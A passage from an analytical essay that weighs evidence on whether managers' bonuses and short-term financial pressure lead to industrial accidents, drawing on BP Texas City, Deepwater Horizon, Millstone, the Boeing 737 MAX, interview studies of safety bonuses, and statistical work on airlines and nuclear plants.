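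The 2002 study had recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance. To pay for itself just by preventing a $1.5 billion accident, that spending would have had to cut the chance of one by about 16 percentage points. But by August 2004 the refinery had already lost $136 million that year to fires and other process safety failures, so the spending looks like a good investment even for BP's shareholders. However, most of the $235 million was for tanks, docks and utilities, not process units like the one that exploded.

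### Did the bonuses cause the cuts?

The investigators' figures support what Hopkins and Maslen wrote about BP's bonuses. At Texas City, cost counted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which did not include deaths, and BP raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004. The Baker Panel found that before 2006 the head of refining and marketing had only one safety target in his contract, which covered injuries that kept people off work.

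Until 2003 the bonus formula included how promptly the refinery completed its process safety tasks, such as repairs required after an audit. BP then removed this measure. The share of tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the bonus may not explain all of it. The episode still comes close to an experiment, and is better evidence than most inquiries produce, because BP changed the reward without any change in the hazard.

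The evidence shows that bonuses affected which jobs people finished, but not that they caused the 25% budget cuts, which were made on orders from London. A plant manager on a flat salary would have received the same orders. Managers did not have to obey in full, though. In 1999 the head of another BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make the full cut.

BP's own task force had already made the same diagnosis after accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. It concluded that managers' performance contracts had reinforced a focus on short-term costs, and that the company had "unofficially sacrificed" safety to those costs.

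The Baker Panel's comparison of the five refineries complicates the case against bonuses, because employees' attitudes differed widely even though all five sites had bonus schemes built on the same broad framework. When the panel asked employees whether short-term financial goals left the commitment to process safety intact, 83% agreed at Cherry Point, in Washington state, and 80% at Carson, in California, compared with 69% at Whiting, 56% at Texas City and 54% at Toledo.

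Managers' tenure fits the pattern better. The three refineries with the lowest scores were Texas City, which had eight plant managers in six years, an average of nine months each, Toledo, which had five, and Whiting, which had four. However, Cherry Point and Carson had both belonged to ARCO, and their stronger safety cultures largely dated from before BP bought them. With only five refineries, nobody can separate the effects of tenure and previous ownership. The panel also thought that the turnover at Texas City came mainly from BP's repeated reorganisations. Managers who stay for nine months have little reason to care about corrosion, but none of them could have been responsible for a decade of cuts. The cuts seem to have built up gradually under successive managers rather than come from one person's decision to take a risk.

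### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, a blowout at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. BP had since begun to reform bonuses at its refineries, but the Baker Panel had not looked at drilling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that individual performance plans at BP lacked measures of process safety, and that bonuses at Transocean, which owned the rig, put too little emphasis on process safety.

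Injury statistics were misleading here too. On the day of the blowout, visiting executives were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved the companies time and money, whether intentionally or not. This is weaker evidence than that from Texas City, because a quick decision on a rig hired at a high daily rate will nearly always save money, even when it is the right decision.

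### Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities, a large New England electricity company, ran the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), the economist Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal trace the station's decline to the company executives' strategy, adopted in the mid-1980s, of holding down nuclear costs.

The best known of the employees who resisted is George Galatis, an engineer who objected to how the station refuelled one of its reactors. Crews moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool at once, which shortened the shutdown, but the plant's licence did not allow it. *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three of the station's reactors were out of service, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not let them restart without its approval. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the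 third never did.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that the executives could foresee that their savings made a forced shutdown more likely, and went ahead. If so, they are the closest to amoral calculators in these cases. But the risk they knowingly took would have been that of a shutdown rather than a meltdown. They may have believed that the reactors were safe and the regulator was fussy, and so taken a commercial risk without thinking they were endangering anyone. They could also have known that a risk existed without thinking it likely.

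The timing supports the short-termism argument. About ten years passed between the start of the strategy and the shutdown, long enough for an executive to collect the benefits and retire. The case cannot show that underfunding causes accidents, because Millstone did not have one. A regulator stepped in first, as it should, but the prospect of intervention had not been enough to keep spending up. Determining whether other nuclear operators behaved the same way requires statistical evidence.

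### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

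The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, describes intense pressure to compete with Airbus, whose fuel-efficient A320neo was winning orders from Boeing's customers. Boeing's main selling point was that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Southwest had ordered hundreds of aircraft, so a regulator's decision to require the training could cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars.

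This affected how Boeing described the software to outsiders. According to minutes from 2013, staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training, so they decided to describe it as part of an existing system. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

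The transport department's inspector general added in 2021 that the regulator's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash.

There is less evidence of cost-cutting in the design itself. The committee found that managers had reduced the hours for some testing and simulator work. An engineer also complained that managers had rejected a backup system for checking airspeed because of its cost and its possible effect on training. But no document shows that Boeing used a single sensor to save money, and the aircraft already had a second one. The documents do establish that Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid simulator training and worked hard to avoid it. The pressure came from sales over many years and had little to do with anyone's annual bonus.

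It is still unclear who knew what. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request.

Official findings from 2025 concern the factory more than the design. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, killing nobody, because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed fines of $3.1 million. Its allegations included one clear instance of production pressure, in which a Boeing employee pressed a colleague to approve an aircraft that did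 not meet the standards so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

### The companies nobody investigates

The four cases support the steps of the argument to different degrees:

| | Rewards favoured near-term results | Prevention was underfunded | Rewards caused the underfunding | Underfunding caused an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Yes | Very probably | In part | Probably, with other causes |
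| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Unclear | Not shown | Unclear |
| Northeast Utilities | Pressure on the company; pay less clear | Probably | Plausible | No accident |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pressure on the company, not mainly through pay | Pilot training, yes | Yes, through sales | Probably, with design errors |

The first column is the strongest but may also be the least informative. Suppose 80 of 100 refineries cut their maintenance heavily and five of the 100 explode. Even if the cuts had no effect on the risk of explosion, investigators would expect to find them at four of the five.

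Heavy cutting may well have been common, since refineries across the United States used Solomon's comparisons. In 1994 consultants told Amoco that it would have to cut 18% of its staff at two refineries, including Texas City, to match the leanest quarter of the industry. Only a quarter of refineries can be in that group, so if all of them aim for it, staffing keeps falling everywhere.

The economist John Kay made the case for the managers in a column written while oil was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that economic activity would stop if safety always came first. Managers have to balance the cost of preventing problems against the cost of fixing them, and no formula gives the right answer. They will sometimes get it wrong, and even when they get it right, there will be an occasional accident and people will condemn them in hindsight. Kay did not claim to know whether BP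 had been reckless or unlucky.

Yet Kay also thought that quarterly earnings reports pushed managers towards cuts they would later regret. He recalled an executive at a newly privatised British water company, who told him that if the company sacked everyone except the billing staff, profits would soar and the water would keep flowing for a while. The executive expected his company and its rivals to make round after round of savings until something went badly wrong, and hoped to have retired by then. The disaster happened on the railways instead. This is only one person's account, but it is a rare one from a company that cut costs and, as far as Kay's story goes, avoided a disaster. The executive also described the incentive before any accident had given him a reason to.

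Hindsight is less of a problem at Texas City than Kay's argument suggests. The refinery's poor ranking, the consultants' survey and the warning that someone would die all predate the explosion. In August 2004 the process safety manager calculated that Texas City accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process safety failures that year. Contractors who worked at several plants in the area told the consultants that Texas City had hazards they would not find elsewhere. The people making these comparisons did not know which refinery would explode. But investigators still chose which of 30,000 documents to quote, and any large company where people worry about safety will have some alarming memos on file.

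The investigators' conclusions are also not fully independent of the sociologists' work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board modelled its inquiry on the one into the loss of *Columbia*, for which Vaughan had worked, and it cited Hopkins and Reason on how organisations fail. Leveson sat on the Baker Panel. When these inquiries blamed culture and management attention, they were partly applying theories that their members and advisers already held, so the completion rates, budgets and emails are better evidence than the conclusions.

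The most useful comparison might be with the BP refinery whose manager refused to make the full cut in 1999. If that refinery later had far fewer leaks and fires than refineries in similar condition that made the full cut, this would be stronger evidence of the cuts' effect than another warning found in Texas City's files.

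## Interviews with managers and the design of bonuses

After the Texas City explosion, the Baker Panel recommended that a significant share of refinery managers' pay should depend on process safety. Other companies recognised that the criticism of BP's bonuses also applied to them, and several added measures of process safety to their own schemes. Such measures can help only if bonuses affect how managers treat the risk of a major accident and a company can measure that risk well enough to pay people for reducing it.

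Maslen and Hopkins examined both conditions in eleven oil and gas, petrochemical, pipeline and mining companies, in *Do incentives work?* (2014) and again in *Risky Rewards* (2015). They read documents the companies provided and interviewed the senior people who could best explain each bonus scheme. In some companies they also asked senior managers how they responded to the scheme. Most of the companies were large, publicly traded multinationals, and none was a national oil company. All had agreed to take part, and a company embarrassed by its bonuses would presumably have been less willing to hand over the documents.

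### What the companies paid for

In 2012 safety counted for 30% of the annual bonus of BP's top executives, the highest share that Hopkins and Maslen had seen. The bonus used one measure of personal safety, the rate of recordable injuries, and one of process safety, the number of leaks and spills. Process safety had at least as much weight as personal safety. This was a big change from Texas City, where safety had counted for 10% and was measured only by injuries.

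But in the industry generally, financial results counted for more than safety in bonuses, and often for far more among the most senior leaders. Several of the eleven companies also had a "financial gate", which could block the annual bonus if financial results were poor. A manager at one of these companies might earn nothing for safety in a bad year, when the pressure to cut maintenance is likely to be strongest.

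Companies also tend to include safety in the annual bonus but not in long-term pay, which seems poorly suited to accidents that may take decades to happen. In *Constructing safety*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2018) read the annual reports of listed Australian construction companies. All of the companies said they were strongly committed to safety, but their long-term executive plans depended only on financial measures. In *Paying well by paying for good*, the consultancy PwC found a similar pattern among Britain's 100 largest listed companies. Of these, 37% had social, environmental or governance targets in the annual bonus, with an average weight of 15%. Social targets, which include health and safety, were the most common. Only 19% had targets of any of these kinds in their long-term plans, and most of those targets were environmental.

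### What managers said about money

Managers disliked the idea that money might influence their decisions about safety. Maslen and Hopkins nevertheless concluded from the managers' accounts of their daily work that incentives did affect their priorities. In *Safety management through values*, Maslen (2019) reports the same tension in interviews with 41 senior managers, who often said that values alone made them act safely but went on to describe conflicts between safety and business goals.

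It is hard to know which part of such an interview to believe. A manager might say "Money doesn't affect my safety decisions" whether or not it was true, because it is the respectable answer. But a researcher who discounts that answer has to rely on interpreting the rest of the conversation. Neither study measured what the managers spent on prevention or how many accidents followed, so neither can show whether money affected their safety decisions.

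Maslen and Hopkins argued that a bonus works not only through greed but also through people's need for approval and their wish to have their contribution recognised. Every six or twelve months, a manager typically discussed their performance with a superior. The bonus depended more on the superior's overall judgement than on the targets in the written agreement. A large bonus was therefore a form of congratulation and a small one a criticism, which could matter a great deal even to a manager who did not need the money.

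If this is right, the earlier calculation for the refinery manager leaves out part of the incentive. The manager gained $300,000 by cutting the prevention programme, but a manager who gained only $3,000 might still cut it if good cost figures impressed the boss. The wish for approval could also explain why BP's managers watched the numbers that counted towards their bonuses.

A company may be able to get much of the effect of a bonus without paying one. The writer Daniel Pink argues that job satisfaction motivates people better than money does, and at least one of the eleven companies was persuaded by his work to replace parts of its bonus scheme with conversations that the chief executive began and managers passed down through the organisation. Hopkins and Maslen reply that much of the research on monetary rewards ignores the approval that comes with a bonus in a real company. They conclude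 that a company that pays bonuses for financial results must also pay them for preventing major accidents. But a company could also restore the balance by paying for neither, which is the best option in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when important work is hard to measure.

One company included safety in the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers. According to Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's discussion of the book, these managers then gave safety a lot of attention, and other staff noticed. "If a finance person says that safety comes first, people believe it," one participant said. This illustrates how a bonus can work as a signal, although it is one person's account of one company.

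Interviews with less senior staff are less encouraging. *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) describes a study of 48 employees, from all levels of a multinational energy company, whose annual bonus depended partly on injuries and releases of hazardous material. Nearly all thought this link made no tangible difference to safety. They had little idea how the company calculated the bonus, and the figures covered the whole organisation, so nothing they did at their own site could change them much. *Do rewards affect a company's safety performance?* (Van de Ven, 2015) reports a similar result from a Dutch case study. Safety counted towards performance pay at a company with high-risk activities, but the people interviewed did not experience it as part of their pay.

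These findings may be compatible with those of Maslen and Hopkins, because a senior manager has a personal agreement and a boss who discusses it, while a technician gets a share of a group bonus. Quite a few of the 48 employees still wanted safety to stay in the bonus because it showed that safety mattered alongside profit and production. So they understood the signal, but most did not think it changed what they did.

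### Hiding injuries

Bonuses for low injury rates seem to change what people report. Before the study of the 48 employees, the same team interviewed senior leaders from 27 high-hazard companies. Leaders from 26 of the companies described harmful effects of safety bonuses, especially under-reporting. About 85% of the oil and gas companies in the sample linked bonuses to safety results, compared with about 20% of those in aviation and nuclear power, but with only 27 companies in total, each percentage must be based on a small number of companies.

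Peters and Kosmoski, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describe visits to five underground coal mines between 2009 and 2012. Four of the mines offered everyone money or prizes if nobody reported an injury during a set period, such as a month. At one mine, a shift had reported no injuries for more than 500 days. A miner said that during that time people had broken a leg and a foot, taken a day off to see a doctor, and then come back to sit in the office. Another miner knew someone who had kept quiet about an injury because the whole shift would have been angry at losing the bonus.

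The miners feared retaliation as well as losing their bonuses. Of the 1,356 who answered a survey, only 46% agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation against people who raised concerns. At such a mine, some injuries would probably go unreported even without a safety bonus.

All five mines also paid bonuses for producing coal. Once or twice a year, miners have to take apart the huge machine that cuts the coal, move it and reassemble it. One mine offered a bonus for finishing the move on time and an equal bonus for finishing it without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. A miner said that the bonus for speed "makes people hurry and it's gonna bite us one of these times". The crew could lose that bonus by working more slowly, but they could sometimes collect both by hurrying and not reporting injuries.

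Some people go further than keeping quiet and falsify records. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reports that a jury in Tennessee convicted a contractor's former safety manager of fraud for falsifying safety records at three nuclear power plants. The false records, which covered injuries to workers and not the condition of the reactors, helped the contractor collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses from the plants' owner.

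Under-reporting also makes the newer statistical work on executive pay harder to interpret. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper from a 2022 accounting conference, finds more injuries at companies where bonuses respond strongly to general performance, which supports the short-termism argument. It also finds fewer injuries at companies that link executives' pay to workplace safety. This might mean that such pay reduces injuries, but executives whose pay depends on the injury rate also have a reason to tolerate under-reporting, and companies that already take safety seriously may be more likely to link pay to it.

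The same paper finds that injuries rose at companies whose boards gained an independent majority after a reform of American corporate law, and that these companies became less likely to use safety pay. Because the reform came from outside the companies, this is a better test of cause and effect. The result suggests that outside directors may care more about this year's earnings than about safety, although many people would expect them to restrain short-sighted managers.

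### Measuring the risk of a major accident

A company can avoid some of these problems by paying bonuses for process safety instead of low injury rates. There is some evidence that this changes what people do, since Texas City finished fewer of its process safety tasks on time after BP took them out of the bonus formula. A large gas leak is also harder to hide than a sprained wrist. But somebody still has to estimate how much gas escaped, and if only leaks above a certain size count towards the bonus, that person has a reason to estimate low.

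Another difficulty is that serious leaks are few enough for chance to have a large effect on the yearly count. Suppose a plant has an average of four serious leaks a year, and they happen at random. Even if nothing about the plant changes, it will have two or fewer in about 24% of years, and a manager with a bonus for halving the number of leaks would collect it in those years. Counting smaller leaks as well would reduce the effect of chance, but small leaks may have different causes from the large ones that the company most wants to prevent.

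An alternative is to count precautions, such as completed inspections. Safety specialists call this a lead indicator because it comes before any failure, whereas a lag indicator counts failures that have already happened. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found this distinction much less clear than the one between personal and process safety. A leak, for example, comes after a maintenance failure but may come before an explosion.

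An indicator also has to match the hazard. In *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a paper for the federal inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Hopkins wrote that the industry had made considerable progress on process safety indicators but had not focused on blowouts. A drilling manager could have an excellent record on leaks and still be in charge of a dangerous well. Judith Hackitt, then chair of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, wrote in an endorsement of Hopkins and Maslen's book that all major hazard industries still had "a very long way to go" in developing meaningful indicators. If she was right, the companies that took the Baker Panel's advice were paying bonuses for process safety before they could measure it well.

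### Rewarding particular safety work

Hopkins and Maslen also suggest rewarding people who take the initiative on major hazards, particularly by reporting something that could lead to disaster. This gives staff a reason to report problems that a bonus for few incidents would encourage them to keep quiet about. Peters and Kosmoski similarly recommend rewarding miners for actions such as checking methane levels and correcting hazards. Only one of the five mines they studied systematically rewarded people for preventing accidents.

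Wilde, a psychologist who studied how people respond to risk, argued that schemes should reward people for not having accidents rather than for wearing safety glasses or obeying particular rules. Rewarding one careful habit does not necessarily make someone more careful in other ways. His objection to rewarding specific behaviours is reasonable, but major accidents are too rare for his alternative to work.

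Paying people for reports can also produce many irrelevant ones, like the staff observations at Texas City. A company could reward only the reports that turn out to be important, but then somebody has to decide which ones are, and a manager who has just cut the maintenance budget may not welcome a report about the effects of the cut.

Rewards for safety do not have to be money. For *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries*, Houette and Mueller-Hirth (2022) interviewed 41 people at eight sites run by one oil and gas contractor in Oman, Malaysia and Mexico. Managers assumed that staff wanted material rewards, but many preferred recognition, training or signs that the company cared about them. Migrant workers in the Middle East liked certificates because these helped them find their next job. A company employee was present at every site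 during the research, which may have led people to speak more favourably about the company. The study did not test whether any of these rewards made the sites safer.

### Deferring the bonus

The most direct remedy for short-termism is to hold back part of a bonus for years and pay it only if nothing goes wrong. Hopkins and Maslen took this idea from the finance industry. It applies mainly to the most senior executives. Reputability (2015), a blog that discussed their proposal, suggested that companies might delay payment until several years after an executive retires. It also noted that the company would have to define what counts as going wrong and put a price on it.

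The amount of money may be a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the refinery manager's bonuses over three years come to $1.2 million with the prevention programme and $1.5 million without it. The company holds the bonuses for another ten years and pays nothing if there is a major accident during the thirteen years. If later managers leave the programme as they find it, the chance of avoiding an accident is 98.7% with the programme and 93.7% without it. On average the manager would receive about $1.18 million by keeping the programme and $1.41 million by cutting it, so they would still cut it. If cutting the programme still added $300,000, deferral would change this decision only if the manager's bonuses with the programme came to more than about $5.6 million over the three years. Some chief executives earn that much, but very few refinery managers do.

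Wu, Li and Yu (2022), in *CEO Inside Debt and Employee Workplace Safety*, test the effect of short-term incentives indirectly by studying "inside debt", the money that a company owes its chief executive in pensions and deferred pay. Executives who are owed a lot should be more cautious, because they could lose much of it if the company fails. Workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses where chief executives held more inside debt, and there was some evidence that these executives spent more on safety. But the link was stronger where insurance premiums depended more on injury claims. This suggests that the executives were partly responding to injuries that happen often enough to cost money every year, so they might not have responded in the same way to the risk of a rare explosion.

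Deferral may also help by keeping people in their jobs. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* finds that giving ordinary employees stock options leads to lower injury rates, partly because those employees stay longer. But staff who hold options gain when the share price rises, so options would not remove the pressure for good short-term earnings.

### Safety staff without a production bonus

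Hopkins now favours changing who makes safety decisions. In an interview with Kerin, *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much* (2024), he recommended a separate line of process safety staff who get no bonus for production, profit or cutting costs, and said that BP had set one up after Deepwater Horizon. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly suggested putting hard-to-measure tasks in a separate job. The arrangement also removes the need for a perfect indicator, because these staff can object to a dangerous saving without losing pay. The plant manager would still have a reason to propose the saving, so the arrangement depends on whether the safety staff can overrule the manager and on who controls their budget.

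## Statistical studies of airlines and nuclear plants

The studies of bonuses could not show whether pay changed the number of accidents. It is easier to study how finances affect safety at airlines and nuclear plants, because regulators count their accidents and equipment failures, and their profits are usually public. But economists have mostly compared safety with profits and ownership, not with managers' pay, so even a clear result would test the short-termism argument only indirectly.

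### Airlines with less money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. She used the earlier year's margin because a crash is expensive, so accidents and low profits would tend to occur in the same year even if money had no effect on safety.

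Rose assumed that accidents happen at random, at a rate that depends on the airline's circumstances:

*expected accidents = departures × exp(b × margin + other factors)*

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, and whether it flew abroad or in Alaska. Airlines in Alaska had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable ones elsewhere. Rose estimated *b*, the effect of profit, at about −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, could expect 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

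This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a 14% fall in accidents to a rise of almost 1%. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. That makes it unlikely that the link arises only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety. The link also held for fatal accidents alone, which made up about one in eight accidents.

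The effect seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines. Among those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the same rise in margin was associated with about 14% to 19% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest, which included American, Delta and United. There were too few accidents to prove that the groups differed, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents.

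The obvious explanation for Rose's results is a shortage of money. An airline that had a bad year may put off maintenance, shorten training or keep old aircraft flying, while a very large one can borrow instead. Rose points out that the Federal Aviation Administration may also watch the largest airlines more closely. The results would also fit if the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline had little left to lose in a crash, like the owners of Shavell's judgment-proof company, or if an airline that might soon disappear saw little point in protecting its reputation. Rose could not separate these explanations with her data.

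One result fits poorly with the idea that a shortage of cash makes airlines less safe. Small airlines reported more incidents after years in which they had more working capital, roughly the money available for everyday bills. Rose found this hard to interpret. Marcus and Nichols also object that she had no direct evidence that less profitable airlines spent less on safety. She inferred it from the accidents.

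Reason reported a 42-fold gap in passengers' risk between the best and worst airlines in 1995, and a swing of 7% or even 19% from one year's profits explains very little of it. The timing also fits poorly with the short-termism argument. Rose could not separate the effects of profits from two or more years earlier, so she mostly measured harm that arrived quickly, when the executive who made the cuts might well still be in the job. Her method would probably miss neglect that takes a decade to cause a crash.

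Later findings on whether airlines' profits are linked to safety are mixed. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer run of American data and again found more accidents where profits were lower. But Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, list an earlier study that found no significant link. One possible reason they mention for the mixed results is that an airline can raise its profits in the short run by cutting safety. If some airlines look profitable because they have skimped on maintenance, a comparison of profits and accidents will understate or hide the harm done by a shortage of money.

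### Airlines close to a target

Peter Madsen, who also studied near misses at airlines, offered a different reason for the mixed results. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether safety rises or falls steadily with profit. Madsen's 2013 study looked at how far each airline was from its financial target. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents.

According to BYU, where Madsen taught, accidents were most likely when an airline's performance was very close to its target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that performance was above or below the target. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% away from its target would be about 20% less likely to have an accident than one exactly on target. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents and found the same pattern.

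Madsen found that the airlines with the worst financial results were among the safest, whereas they should be the most dangerous if the problem is a shortage of money. Managers chasing a profit target would explain this, because a small saving is worth most to a manager who is only just short of the target. Suppose the refinery manager from the earlier example gets a bonus only if profit reaches $200m. If profit is heading for $195m, cutting the $10m prevention programme secures the bonus. If it is heading for $120m, the cut is too small to help, and at $260m the manager does not need it.

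| Airline's profit | Accident risk if money is the problem | Accident risk if targets are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Far below target | Highest | Low |
| Close to target | In between | Highest |
| Far above target | Lowest | Low |

Rose and Madsen could both be right. Rose looked for a steady rise or fall in accident risk with the level of profit, while Madsen looked for a peak near the profit target. If the peak is real, a study that tests only for a steady trend will find that safety improves with profit when most of the airlines are above target, and worsens with profit when most are below. The two also studied different airlines. Rose's data ended in 1986, and even her "small" airlines were among the bigger ones in the industry, while Madsen's sample was nearly four times as large.

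Madsen's result is closer to the short-termism argument than Rose's, because it concerns a near-term goal rather than a lack of money. But he did not think airline managers were deliberately trading safety for profit. He said people take risks to reach a goal "even if they don't realize they're doing it". The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports that he based the study on the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers aim for a result they consider good enough rather than the best possible one. Researchers cannot use accident counts to distinguish a manager who knowingly takes risks from one who has stopped thinking about maintenance until the end of the year.

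One reason for caution is that the target appears to have been the airline's own recent performance, which may not be the number its managers were trying to hit. Another is that the 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane. A rushed ground crew could easily cause more minor collisions like that without making a crash any more likely.

Madsen expected the same pattern in nuclear power, mining and shipping, though he had not looked at data from those industries. He called airlines a conservative test because they are so safe and heavily regulated. Hopkins and Maslen also treated airlines as an exception. If financial targets increase accidents even at airlines, they may well do more damage at a refinery whose customers never see the plant. The closest evidence from other industries is on worker injuries at companies that only just meet investors' earnings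 forecasts.

### Chief executives and boards

A manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to pay for prevention, so airlines whose leaders are about to retire might have more accidents. Khadivar and colleagues tested whether several features of airline boards and chief executives were linked to accidents, using records of 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. Airlines whose chief executives had been in the job longer had fewer accidents, as did airlines with younger boards. The researchers adjusted for differences in the airlines' finances and in how well their countries enforced the law.

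The findings are less solid than they would be with complete data on all 372 airlines, because information on boards and chief executives existed for only 107 of them. Fewer than 100 of the roughly 1,000 yearly records for those 107 airlines included an accident.

The finding on tenure resembles the pattern at BP's refineries, but it is based on how long chief executives have already served, while the model of the departing manager depends on how much longer they expect to stay. A 64-year-old who has run an airline for fifteen years has a long tenure but probably expects to leave soon. A single underlying problem, such as a bad merger, may also lead an airline to change its chief executive and cause more accidents.

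Age is a more direct measure of how long a manager has left in the job. In a simple comparison, chief executives averaged 61.3 years old at airlines that had an accident that year and 59.7 at those that did not. Directors at the airlines with accidents were also closer to retirement, averaging 9.5 years from age 70, compared with 11.1 at the others. This fits the short-termism argument, but a gap of 1.6 years is small, and large airlines may have both older leaders and more flights on which an accident could happen. There is also a reasonable case against the argument, since Khadivar and colleagues cite research suggesting that older managers take fewer risks.

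In *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024) report that in this sample too, the more profitable of the 372 airlines had fewer accidents. The link depends on adjusting for other differences between airlines. In the raw figures in *Flying safe*, the median profit margin was higher in years with an accident (1.2%) than in years without one (0.9%). However, the airlines that had accidents had less cash and other short-term assets relative to their short-term debts, which fits a shortage of money better than a fixation on targets.

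### Nuclear plants with less money

In a 1990 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alfred Marcus and colleagues examined 74 American nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985. When the utility that owned a plant had a low return on assets (its profit as a share of everything it owned), the plant tended to have more "significant events" in the following period. These include damage to important safety equipment, complicated shutdowns and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Marcus and Nichols, who summarise the work, advise some caution because the researchers tested many variables on few plants, and some of those variables may have been correlated.

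Spending on nuclear safety is hard to study because plants increased it after they got into trouble. Plants with more significant events had more violations of the regulator's rules, and plants with more violations produced less electricity. Between 1985 and 1989, plants on the regulator's watch list raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77%, while plants on average raised theirs by 36%. The watch-list plants were probably making up for earlier neglect, so data from those years alone could make spending look useless.

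Plants that put a larger share of their supervision and engineering budget into operations, rather than maintenance, had fewer significant events. Marcus and Nichols suggest that operations staff see the plant as a whole, while maintenance staff concentrate on particular equipment. But plants with a lot of broken equipment presumably have to hire more maintenance supervisors, so the events could have caused the spending pattern.

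To see what a budget cut does inside a plant, Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 managers at two nuclear sites in 1992 and 1994. They gave the sites the pseudonyms Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven. Both sites used the same type of reactor and had started up at about the same time. Industry experts regarded Medallion Juncture as world class and Peninsula Haven as one of the most troubled sites in the country.

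Medallion Juncture inspected every major component at least every five years, even when the supplier said this was unnecessary. More than 40 people worked on training, and staff turnover was low. The plant also tied managers' incentive pay to fixing persistent problems, the kind of work that bonuses at Texas City did not reward. Peninsula Haven ran its reactors more like a coal plant, where people shovelled in fuel until the boiler broke down and then repaired it. It repeatedly hired new consultants but rarely finished the work they started.

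Then both sites had to cut costs because their owners wanted to compete with cheaper producers. Managers at Medallion Juncture had to trim the budget by up to 4%. The engineers who looked after its systems had more to do and doubted that they could stay as alert as before. During one incident, some people present noticed a problem, but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The regulator sent in a special team. Peninsula Haven cut the number of senior reactor operators and the time they had for retraining, and gave preventive maintenance a low priority. Equipment in one of its reactors was later badly damaged after an operator made a mistake that earlier studies had warned was possible.

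Medallion Juncture responded with closer supervision, more procedures and twice-yearly reports on human error. This made it more like Peninsula Haven, which had always reacted to problems after they occurred. Neither site had a catastrophe, but Marcus and Nichols say it is unclear whether such measures restore a plant's earlier level of safety.

The decline of the better plant is a useful observation, but a 4% budget cut seems unlikely to have caused all of it. Medallion Juncture's equipment was wearing out, its experienced staff were ageing, and a shrinking industry made them hard to replace. Both sites cut their budgets, so there was no similar plant without a cut to show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

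### Plants sold to profit-seeking owners

A change in the American electricity industry provided that kind of comparison. Most nuclear plants had belonged to utilities whose prices regulators set to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed to merchant generators, companies that sold electricity at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money, as the short-termism argument would seem to predict.

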